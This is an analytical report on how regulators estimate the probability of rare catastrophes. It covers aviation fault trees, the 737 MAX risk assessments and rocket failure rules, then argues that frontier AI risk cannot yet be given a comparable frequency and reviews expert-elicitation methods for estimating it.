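Air traffic specialists face a similar problem when they decide how far apart aircraft should fly, because they can't wait for collisions to learn whether a smaller distance is safe. In *Analysis of Long-Range Air Traffic Systems* (1966), P. G. Reich developed a way to calculate the collision rate from how often aircraft pass each other and how far they stray from their assigned positions.

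ICAO used a model of this kind when it reduced the vertical distance between aircraft cruising at high altitude from 2,000 feet to 1,000. Its *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) sets a target of 2.5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour for collisions caused by errors in height-keeping equipment. It assumes that an aircraft passes 2.5 others per hour flying in the opposite direction at the next level. Two passing aircraft collide only if they overlap both sideways and vertically. They overlap sideways in about 6% of passings when both navigate accurately along the same route. The manual limits the probability that they overlap vertically, despite being assigned heights 1,000 feet apart, to 1.7 × 10^-8.

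2.5 × 0.06 × 1.7 × 10^-8 ≈ 2.5 × 10^-9

Analysts can measure the first two factors directly. For the third, they measure many aircraft's height errors, which are nearly all small, and fit a curve to predict how often a very large error will occur. The prediction depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and analysts have the fewest measurements of the large errors, where the normal and double exponential curves differ most. An error of more than six standard deviations has a probability of about 2 × 10^-9 under a normal distribution, but about 2 × 10^-4, or 100,000 times higher, under a double exponential distribution with the same average and spread but thicker tails.

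The model also covers only the errors built into it. If a pilot misunderstands a clearance and climbs to the wrong level, that mistake is not part of any distribution of altimeter errors. ICAO counts such mistakes separately and applies a higher target of 5 × 10^-9 to all causes together.

### When a panel can rely on opinion

Fault trees and collision models produce what the FAA calls analytical data, numbers derived from analysis or logic. Order 8040.4C ranks analytical data above empirical data, which come from observing or simulating the effect, and puts judgmental data, or expert opinion, last. Its example is the chance of rolling two sixes. An analyst can multiply 1/6 by 1/6 to get 1/36, throw the dice many times and count the double sixes, or ask somebody who knows about dice.

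The FAA prefers analysis because it typically has the smallest margin of error. This is clearly true of dice, whose properties are well known. But analysts can multiply the probabilities for an aircraft system correctly and still use a fault tree that omits a shared power supply, and the margin of error will not reflect the omission. The FAA does tell teams to consider whether analytical data apply to the system as it is now and will be, and to supplement them with other kinds of data where appropriate.

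The ATO also treats expert opinion as a fallback when data and modelling fail. The FAA's air traffic manual tells panels to look for objective evidence first, such as records of similar changes, test data, modelling or simulation. If they find no quantitative data, they must document both where they looked and their qualitative assessment.

Panels also rely on opinion before they rate any likelihood. The ATO asks them to consider only "credible" effects, which it defines as those reasonable to expect within the 30-year life of a typical air traffic system. Panel members picture the sequence of events and ask whether that many defences could fail at once. Where records can't settle the question, they have to use judgement, and they don't rate the likelihood of any effect they decide is not credible.

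The order places one explicit limit on opinion. The FAA does not accept a likelihood below "improbable" from an analysis that relies largely on judgement. This excludes only the lowest band, "extremely improbable", which covers likelihoods below 10^-10 per flight hour. A team may still use expert opinion to place a catastrophe between 10^-10 and 10^-9. The large US airlines would have to fly for 167 years without such an event to support even the upper end of that band, so the limit still permits estimates that no expert could have learned from experience. Formal elicitation protocols can make these estimates more careful, but they can't replace the missing flight data.

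### The 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in each case wrong readings from a single sensor led a flight control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had previously considered and rated the possibility that MCAS might activate when it should not.

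The NTSB examined that rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The probability limit for a major failure is about 10^-5 per flight hour, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one, and a major failure requires less detailed analysis. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, trim the aircraft and follow a procedure they already knew.

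Boeing had tested the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, that fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced several alarms at once. They did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing also had evidence against its assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds.

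Assuming that crews always handle a failure correctly can greatly understate the risk. A dangerous failure that occurs at a rate of 10^-5 per hour causes no accidents if crews always handle it correctly. But if they mishandle it once in 100 times, it causes accidents at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophe. To stay within the limit, they could mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times.

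The current guidance, written after the crashes, still includes no probability for this step, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. The FAA now asks manufacturers to verify, in a simulator if necessary, that crews will recognise a failure and can respond in time, and to document the response times. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can still treat the crew's success as certain, though this assumption now has better support than before.

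After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had data from only one event. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates how many accidents a known defect will cause across a fleet. According to the House committee, a 3 December 2018 analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots of the correct procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA's order on risk management acknowledges that a newly discovered risk may have to remain above the normally acceptable level until a fix is ready.

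Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said at a hearing in December 2019 that the estimate had assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The second crash came 97 days after the analysis. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each in service for 30 years, the fewer than 400 aircraft then flying would have had only about a 1% chance of another crash in those 97 days. One crash can't prove that the estimate was too low, but the second crash is hard to reconcile with the assumption about crews.

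TARAM nevertheless estimated the danger much more accurately than the original analysis had. It started from an actual accident and allowed for some crews to fail. Even its optimistic estimate showed that the defect was far too dangerous to leave in place, so the remaining question was how long the aircraft could safely fly before the repair. An error in the estimated rate mattered a great deal for that decision.

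### Estimating a new rocket's chance of failure

Commercial rockets, by contrast, fail often enough for their failures to be counted, but a new one has no flights of its own. The FAA, which licenses US launches, addresses this in Section 450.131 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If a vehicle or stage has completed fewer than two flights, the operator's estimate of its failure probability must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once it has completed two flights, the operator must use the vehicle or stage's own record, including any mishaps and anomalies, in a statistically valid way.

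The rule replaces the missing record with a reference class, and the operator has to justify who belongs in it. Suppose that 12 of 20 comparable rockets failed on their first flight. The estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Now suppose that ten of the 20 came from companies that had already built a successful rocket, and only three of those failed. For another experienced company, the estimate falls to 30%, but the interval widens to between 7% and 65%. The narrower class is more relevant and contains less information. (These counts are invented.)

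The method works because first launches have a lot in common. Each is one clearly defined trial, and the regulation defines what counts as a failure. Failure probabilities are also high enough that analysts can learn something useful from 20 launches. If none of the 20 had failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would still be about 14%, or 15% by the rule-of-three approximation, which is far too high to help an analyst assess a catastrophe expected once in a billion launches.

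### When the argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined a problem common to all very small calculated probabilities in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. A decision-maker needs the probability whether or not the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then:

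P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term contains the calculated number. The second contains the chance that the argument has a flaw, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Ord and colleagues looked for flaws in the theory, the model and the arithmetic. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 thought one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed so much that the yield was about two and a half times what they had predicted. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two groups used different units.

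The FAA's fault tree gives 8.9 × 10^-10 per flight hour for the first term. Suppose one such analysis in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, like a missed connection between two parts, and the true rate in those cases is 10^-5. The second term is then 10^-8, and the total is 1.1 × 10^-8, about 12 times the calculated value. Better components would hardly help, because even if they reduced the calculated rate to 10^-12, the total would fall only to 10^-8. The engineers would do more good by having someone else check the analysis for flaws.

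On the same assumption about flawed cases, an analyst could claim a total likelihood of 10^-11, the FAA order's threshold for disregarding an effect, only if such arguments failed less than once in a million times. To claim 10^-14, the ATO's threshold, the arguments would have to fail less than once in a billion times. People who check calculations may doubt that any analyst is that reliable.

The two numbers in the equation's second term have to come from elsewhere, and a critic could make any calculation look worthless by choosing large ones. A flawed argument can also reach a correct conclusion or overestimate the risk. Aviation has some evidence of whether its conclusions hold up, because it applies similar methods to many systems on many aircraft. If 100 failure conditions each met the 10^-9 limit exactly, the large US airlines would have an average of 18 catastrophes from them in ten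 years, enough to count. The FAA justifies keeping the Concorde numbers partly by citing the acceptable safety of aircraft in service.

This evidence supports the method as a whole more than it supports any single result. If an error meant that a failure condition calculated at 10^-9 per hour really occurred at 10^-8, an aircraft type that flew 30 million hours would still have a 74% chance of never experiencing it.

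## Why frontier AI has no comparable rate

Aviation analysts can check their methods for estimating rare failures against decades of data from aircraft in service, and insurers can check flood models against flood records. Nobody can yet check models of catastrophic AI risk this way, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. These catastrophes have not occurred, and the purpose of modelling them is to assess the risk before they do.

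Missing events are only one of six reasons why AI lacks a rate like aviation's. A reader who rejects one reason can still accept the conclusion based on the others, and better data would weaken some of them more than others.

### The catastrophes have not happened

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so there are no events from which to calculate a frequency. When a type of aviation failure has never occurred, engineers can often estimate its likelihood by combining the failure rates of parts, such as valves and sensors, that have long service histories. An AI model has no such parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers create a model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, rather than by assembling components that people designed and can interpret one by one. The resulting model has no blueprint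 that an engineer could turn into a fault tree.

Some of the events feared from frontier AI do have a history. Criminals broke into companies long before language models existed, and a few groups have tried to use biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 without killing anyone, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. An analyst can count such cases and divide by the number of years covered to get a historical rate.

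This gives a baseline for how often attacks happen or succeed without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model would change that baseline. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such a change for the step of a cyberattack on a large company in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. They started from a 25% chance of success without a language model. Experts thought the models of early 2025 would raise this to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises in a hacking test would raise it to 40–65%.

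Suppose 1,000 attacks a year reach this step. About 250 would succeed without AI and 300 to 350 with it, an increase of 50 to 100. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, 600 to 700 would succeed, an increase of 350 to 450. At best, an analyst could estimate only the 250 from past attacks, but in this study the 25% success rate behind it came from professional forecasters.

Baselines will also become harder to obtain. Jackson and colleagues expect attackers to use AI in ways outsiders cannot easily see, which would leave fewer attacks that researchers could confidently call unaided. Researchers may then have to recruit participants and measure how much a model helps them.

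An analyst could instead compare the years before and after capable models appeared. The comparison might be informative for common crimes, although changes in defences and reporting would also affect it. For a catastrophe larger than any on record, both counts would be zero. Loss of control over an AI model has no earlier baseline because no capable models existed in the earlier period.

### Nobody agrees what to divide by

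A record with no events can still put an upper limit on a rate, as the rule of three did for flight hours, but only if the analyst knows how much activity the record covers. For AI, the analyst could measure that activity in calendar years, model releases, conversations with users, or agent-hours (the hours AI agents spend working on their own).

Releases are the easiest to count from public information. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. About 26 models set a record on this index from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is a reasonable stand-in for the number of releases that advanced the frontier.

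The count depends on which models are included. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader by mid-2026, which makes 18 models including GPT-4. Epoch AI's scores add four models that beat the old record on the same day as an even stronger one, such as GPT-5.4 alongside GPT-5.4 Pro. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led by one point when Epoch announced its score, but it sits just below GPT-5.5 Pro in another edition of the table. The total is 26 with all of these and the later GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, or 21 without the four same-day models and Fable 5.

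If each of the 26 had the same independent probability p of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^26. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 0.109

The record therefore cannot rule out a risk of nearly 11% per release. Counting 21 releases instead would raise that upper bound to 13%, so the exact count matters little. Lowering it to 1% would require about 300 such releases without a catastrophe, which would take 40 years at the same pace.

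The table applies the same count of zero to the other units. The agent-hour and conversation totals are invented, and the last column uses the ATO's bands only to show how differently a reader might describe the results.

| Unit | Exposure without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound per unit | ATO band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 3.5 | 0.86 | Frequent |
| Record-setting release | 26 | 0.11 | Frequent |
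| Agent-hour | 1 billion | 3 × 10^-9 | Extremely remote |
| Conversation | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^-12 | Extremely improbable |

The largest bound is nearly 300 billion times the smallest. Much of this gap comes from the different units, as with a rate per landing and a rate per flight hour. But the bounds still differ when an analyst converts them all to the coming year. Suppose that year has eight record-setting releases, as many conversations as all previous years combined, and ten times as many agent-hours as all previous years combined. The upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes that year is then about 0.9 if the analyst counts years or releases, 3 if they count conversations, and 30 if they count agent-hours.

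The four answers would match only if AI use stayed constant. When use grows, choosing a unit requires an assumption about what drives the risk. An analyst who counts years assumes that ten times as much agent activity would leave the risk unchanged, while one who counts agent-hours assumes that it would increase the risk tenfold.

Aviation also has several units, and the FAA chooses the one that best tracks a hazard's opportunities to cause harm. AI assessors could do the same, perhaps counting criminal attempts for cyberattacks and unsupervised agent-hours for loss of control, which would be better than using a single unit for everything. But the most relevant activity is often hidden. Criminals conceal their attempts, and people who download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal parameters) can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see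 what they do. AI also has no stable ratio for converting one unit into another, such as aviation's average of two hours per US airline flight.

A release also has no clear end. GPT-4 has had more than three years to contribute to a catastrophe and Astra only a couple of months, but the calculation treats each as one completed trial.

### One release is a weak guide to the next

The 11% bound assumed that all 26 releases carried the same risk. Aircraft of one type nearly meet that assumption because each must conform to the approved design. Developers intend each new AI model to differ from the last, and capabilities have been improving faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in two recent years as in the two before, with the change around April 2024. It found a similar but smaller acceleration in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models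 can complete.

GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was Astra's 169, and the new score was higher than the earlier trend had predicted. Epoch had changed its scoring method by then, but this moved recent models' scores by only about a point on average. Index points do not measure danger, but they do show that an analyst who counts GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 as two trials of the same thing is using the idea of a reference class loosely.

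Models released within days of each other can have different strengths too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall in September and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. If a feared cyberattack depends mainly on skill with software, the model with the lower overall score may be the more relevant precedent.

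If only models above some level of ability could help cause a particular catastrophe, weaker models would not have produced one however people used them. Their clean records therefore provide no evidence about stronger models. The upper bound on the catastrophe rate rises quickly as the relevant class of models shrinks.

| Past releases able to contribute | 95% upper bound per release |
|---|---|
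| 26 | 11% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |

Someone might reply that AI progress is fast but fairly regular, so perhaps an analyst could plot risk against capability and read off the value for the next model. Analysts often estimate how a risk changes with a measurable quantity, such as the dose of a drug, without needing every case to be identical. The FAA also accepts the record of earlier rockets as evidence about a new one.

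An analyst can fit such a curve only if there have been catastrophes at some levels of capability. With none, very different curves fit the record well. One might give every release a 1% risk, while another might keep the risk near zero up to a score of 175 and then raise it to 50%. The chance of 26 releases without a catastrophe is 77% under the flat curve and almost 100% under the steep one. The two curves would support opposite decisions about a model that scores 180, and the record only slightly favours the steep, more alarming one. An analyst would need other reasons to choose between them.

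Rapid turnover also limits how much anyone can learn about the most capable model before another overtakes it. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since then, the median leader has held the top position for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. Older models remain in use and their records continue to grow, but those records cover models less capable than the current leader.

### Copies of a model share its flaws

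A popular model may handle millions of tasks in a day, but they aren't independent trials because every copy runs on the same parameters. If they were independent, a single day would provide more evidence than a century of rocket launches. A prompt that defeats the safeguards in one copy will probably defeat them in the others, and a situation that leads one agent to act dangerously may have the same effect on the rest. The ATO treats redundant computers that run the same software as a source of common cause failure for this reason.

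Survey statisticians have a rough way to adjust for such similarity. If each group contains m observations and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group, then n observations are worth only about:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, every observation counts in full. When it is 1, each group counts as a single observation. Suppose that 26 models have each handled a million tasks without a catastrophe, and that ρ is only 0.01 for tasks handled by the same model. The 26 million tasks are then worth about 2,600 independent ones. The upper bound rises from about one in 9 million to about one in 900. Having a billion tasks per model would barely help, because each model still could not contribute more than about 100 independent observations. (Nobody knows the real value of ρ, and it probably differs between harms.)

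Shared flaws also have an advantage that supports the case for staged release. A developer can give a model to a small group, watch what happens, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Because all copies are alike, a flaw that appears among the first users will also be in the copies everyone else would receive. The developer can fix every copy at once, while an airline may have to bring every aircraft into a hangar.

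Releasing a model to an early group first works well for finding flaws that appear often. Suppose the early group runs 100,000 sessions, and a flaw causes serious harm once in 10 million. The group has a 1% chance of discovering it, and even that assumes the sessions are reasonably independent. If the developer then opens the model to everyone and users run a billion sessions, the expected number of harmful cases is 100.

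The first users may also differ from later ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partner organisations used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before it was open to the public. This gave defenders a head start, but it could not show how often criminals would succeed with the model, because Anthropic had chosen partners who were not criminals. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that laboratory tests cannot settle how AI systems will behave in other environments or when they interact with users and one another.

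Staged release can reduce harm even when it provides little information about the rate of the worst outcomes. It is least useful for open-weight models because a developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### Attackers and defenders adapt

Criminals can change targets when they learn which attacks companies expect, and companies can change their defences when they see a new attack. By contrast, publishing a valve's failure rate does not make the valve more likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. In practice, both sides may change tactics during an attack that lasts for days, and their usual methods change from month to month.

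Software updates show why even the direction of the change can be hard to predict. Epoch AI reported that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Finding flaws lets developers repair them, which should make attacks harder. But attackers can also use a published repair to find the original flaw, and users who have not installed the update remain exposed.

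Epoch's researchers tested how well an AI model could exploit that delay by giving GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, access to published fixes for the Firefox browser in an isolated environment. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human input. It failed against Chrome, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger model might change that. An analyst who had estimated the danger from unpatched browsers from the work of human specialists would now need a new estimate.

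Police forces and insurers calculate rates for crimes even when the perpetrators adapt. Burglars respond to better locks, yet last year's burglary rate is a useful guide to this year's. A critic could reasonably expect the same of cybercrime, with attackers and defenders improving together and the overall rate changing only slowly.

Past frequencies may be a usable guide to common cybercrimes, as they are to burglary. Burglaries are so numerous that an analyst soon notices when the rate changes and can correct the estimate. For a catastrophe that has not happened, there are no events from which to make that correction. The underlying rate could rise tenfold after a new model appears and fall again after a round of fixes, while the recorded count stayed at zero.

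### The first event could end the series

Much of what people know about aviation safety comes from accidents. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators could still correct their mistake by grounding the aircraft. Some feared AI catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

A catastrophe that killed everyone could never appear in the historical record, because nobody would be left to record it. Philosophers dispute how much this should weaken the evidence from past survival, but crash records don't have this problem, because crashes leave plenty of people to count them.

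Some events that lawmakers call catastrophic are less extreme. Jackson and colleagues summarise California's Senate Bill 53 as covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Society could survive many events of that size, so an analyst could in principle calculate a frequency once enough had occurred.

The series would involve great harm, and its first estimates would still be imprecise. If one of the 26 releases had caused such an event, the estimate would be 3.8% per release, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to about 20%. Twelve events, as in the cabin pressure example, would narrow the interval considerably, but at the legal threshold they would also mean more than 600 deaths or $12 billion in damage. Developers and governments would presumably change models, safeguards and laws after the first event, as they should, and the next releases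 would then belong to a different reference class.

Smaller failures might give warning before the first catastrophe. Incidents in 2026 make that plausible for some kinds of harm, but an analyst would still need to know how often a small failure leads to a large one.

### Why "never happened" does not mean "improbable"

An assessor who applied ICAO's wording for "improbable" to an AI catastrophe could quickly reach a reassuring rating, but would be mistaking a lack of data for a measurement of the risk.

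The FAA's air traffic manual warns that zero frequency does not mean zero likelihood, for two reasons. A facility may have had incidents that nobody reported, or it may not yet have encountered the conditions that would expose the worst outcome. The manual tells assessors to challenge the belief that something will not happen because it has not happened before.

The warning about conditions applies especially to AI. An air traffic procedure might work for years and fail only when heavy traffic coincides with bad weather. For an AI catastrophe, the missing condition might be a model that can carry out every step of an attack, or a criminal group with access to such a model and a reason to use it. Each release can create conditions that no earlier model faced, so the years without a catastrophe before it may not have included the conditions that could cause one.

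*Dark Speculation* (2025) connects this to what it calls the Lucretius problem, named after the Roman poet who remarked that people take the largest thing they have seen for the largest that exists. The paper also argues that frontier AI involves "radical uncertainty", in which nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. An assessor cannot assign a likelihood to an event that nobody has thought of.

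A record with no catastrophes is still evidence of low risk, and it is stronger evidence the less likely such a record would be if the risk were high. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally plausible that each release carries a 0.1% or a 5% risk of catastrophe. The chance of 26 releases without a catastrophe is 97% in the first case and 26% in the second, so the record should raise the assessor's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 79%. If only the last three releases could have caused a catastrophe, that confidence should rise to just 54%.

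Rating the event "likely" because nobody can rule it out would be equally wrong. The 11% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate that one release in nine will end in catastrophe, and a true risk of one in a billion would fit the same record. An assessor with no other evidence should report the range without choosing a row of the matrix. If the procedure requires a one-word rating, the assessor should say that it rests on judgement rather than on the absence of past events.

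### What better records could change

Some of these gaps exist because nobody has collected the data. Developers could log agent-hours and conversations under shared definitions, separating agents that can act on outside systems from those that only answer questions. These logs would provide a denominator for much of the activity on the developers' own services, though they would not cover what people do with downloaded models. Researchers could repeat the same uplift trials with each new model to track changes that cannot be measured from past attacks. Investigators could record whether attackers used AI, which vulnerability databases usually omit.

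The ATO requires proof that a safeguard works before counting it, and records could also provide that proof. For frontier AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well safeguards work as severely limited, partly because some controls are too new to have a sustained record in real conditions. Developers could measure how often a filter stops known kinds of misuse and whether its performance declines as users find ways around it. These measurements would be frequencies, with countable events and exposure.

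Better records would only partly solve the problem of differences between releases. If developers tracked common, minor harms in the same way for several years, analysts could see whether those harms rise steadily with capability or jump at certain levels. That would give analysts some basis for choosing between a flat curve and a steep one for minor harms, but any claim that catastrophes follow the same curve would still be an assumption.

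Logging cannot make up for the lack of catastrophes to count, the dependence between copies of a model, or changes in attackers' methods during the count. Even if developers recorded 30 billion agent-hours without a catastrophe, which would give a nominal upper bound of 10^-10 per hour, those hours would come from already outdated models. An analyst would still have to argue that the next model was similar enough for the bound to apply.

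## Expert judgement as a substitute

An assessor without a usable rate can ask experts for an estimate. FAA panels may do this, within limits, when records and modelling fail to provide one. Few records are relevant to an AI catastrophe, so an estimate of its likelihood has to rest mostly on expert opinion.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting experts' opinions. It takes longer than a show of hands, but the result of a show of hands would depend on how each expert read the question and who spoke first, as well as on what the experts know.

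### From a question to a probability

Analysts begin by defining the quantity precisely enough that people could later agree on the answer. "Will AI cause a serious cyberattack?" is too vague because it doesn't specify who attacks, how much damage counts as serious or by what date. Even a careful definition can leave gaps. Murray and colleagues gave cybersecurity experts a written scenario in which criminals attack a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The experts still asked how well the company was defended and how long the criminals had to succeed, and several answered under slightly different assumptions.

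The analysts then choose the experts. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that few people know both the relevant field and AI well. Some studies therefore add superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments on subjects such as geopolitics. They usually know less about the field but have more practice estimating probabilities.

Each expert first answers in private, ideally giving a best estimate and an interval that shows how uncertain they are. Two experts may both give a best estimate of 1%, even though one thinks the true value lies between 0.8% and 1.2% and the other would not be surprised by anything from 0.01% to 10%.

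The experts then see each other's estimates and reasons, discuss them, and revise their answers. Finally, the analysts combine the revised answers into a single number or distribution.

Protocols differ mainly in how the experts communicate and in how much each answer counts. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone a summary, and the experts can change their answers in the next. Anonymity gives them less reason to defer to rank. Traditionally, the aim is to move the group towards consensus.

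The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts talk to each other directly to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they don't have to agree. Analysts then combine their estimates mathematically.

Both methods can give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In a 1991 book, the mathematician Roger Cooke set out his classical model, which addresses this problem. Besides the question of interest, the experts answer calibration questions whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

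If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 such questions should fall below the expert's lowest value about once, above the highest about once, and in each of the two middle ranges about nine times. The table compares the results of two invented experts against this pattern.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
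| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.00001 |

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, land at least this far from the expected pattern. Expert B's intervals missed the truth 11 times out of 20 when they should have missed it twice. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's intervals are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. The product is the expert's weight, and here Expert A would get nearly all of the total weight.

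The method needs calibration questions that draw on the same knowledge as the question being studied. A nuclear engineer who will estimate how often a new valve fails can first estimate the failure rates of older valves. For an AI catastrophe, analysts could ask experts about test scores or the results of laboratory trials, but they would have to assume that experts who answer those questions well can also estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe well.

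### Averaging very different answers

When experts roughly agree, the choice of averaging method makes little difference to the combined estimate. But their estimates of very rare events often differ by several powers of ten, and the choice of method can then affect the result more than any one expert's estimate does.

Suppose that one expert puts a catastrophe at 10^-2 and another at 10^-6. The arithmetic mean is:

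(10^-2 + 10^-6) ÷ 2 ≈ 5 × 10^-3

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is:

√(10^-2 × 10^-6) = 10^-4

The same two opinions give a risk of either one in 200 or one in 10,000. The next table shows the effect of adding a third expert who agrees with the second.

| Method | 10^-2 and 10^-6 | 10^-2, 10^-6 and 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5 × 10^-3 | 3.3 × 10^-3 |
| Geometric mean | 10^-4 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |
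| Median | 5 × 10^-3 | 10^-6 |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if the analyst thinks one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which. Each estimate then has a 50% chance of being correct, so the mean is about half of the higher estimate, 10^-2. It would barely change if the second expert lowered their estimate from 10^-6 to 10^-9.

The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are estimating the same quantity and their errors are multiplicative, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It gives the lower and higher estimates equal influence. But if any expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates.

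Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means are misleading when the uncertain inputs span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he prefers to show the whole distribution. With the individual estimates, a reader can at least see whether a mean of 5 × 10^-3 comes from two experts who agree or from two whose estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

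### What AI studies have asked and found

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps criminals create malware. They tied these estimates to a model's results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The difficulty of each exercise is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five exercises with times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest exercise the model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help.

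The online workshop lasted two hours. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read about an exercise and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine took part, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the results for the harder exercises come from five people.

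These five worked in two separate groups, which disagreed. For the second-hardest exercise, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. Compared with the 25% baseline, the first group thought such a model would add about 33 percentage points and the second only 8. The first group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that had it. The second thought hacking exercises were too tidy to resemble real malware development.

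More discussion might not have closed this gap, because the experts disagreed mostly about what the test results meant. Discussion did bring estimates closer together within a group. In the group with the higher estimates, one expert raised an initial answer of 40% to 55%. The experts also saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

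*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of risk, from false information to weapons and cyberattacks. The study ran between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. For each risk in their area of knowledge, experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of severity to estimate how likely each was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

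On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These are arithmetic means, and the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. A mean of 21.5% could come from everyone answering about 21.5%, or from a fifth answering 80% and the rest 7%. The 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how much the mean might vary across samples of similar experts, not how accurate their estimates are.

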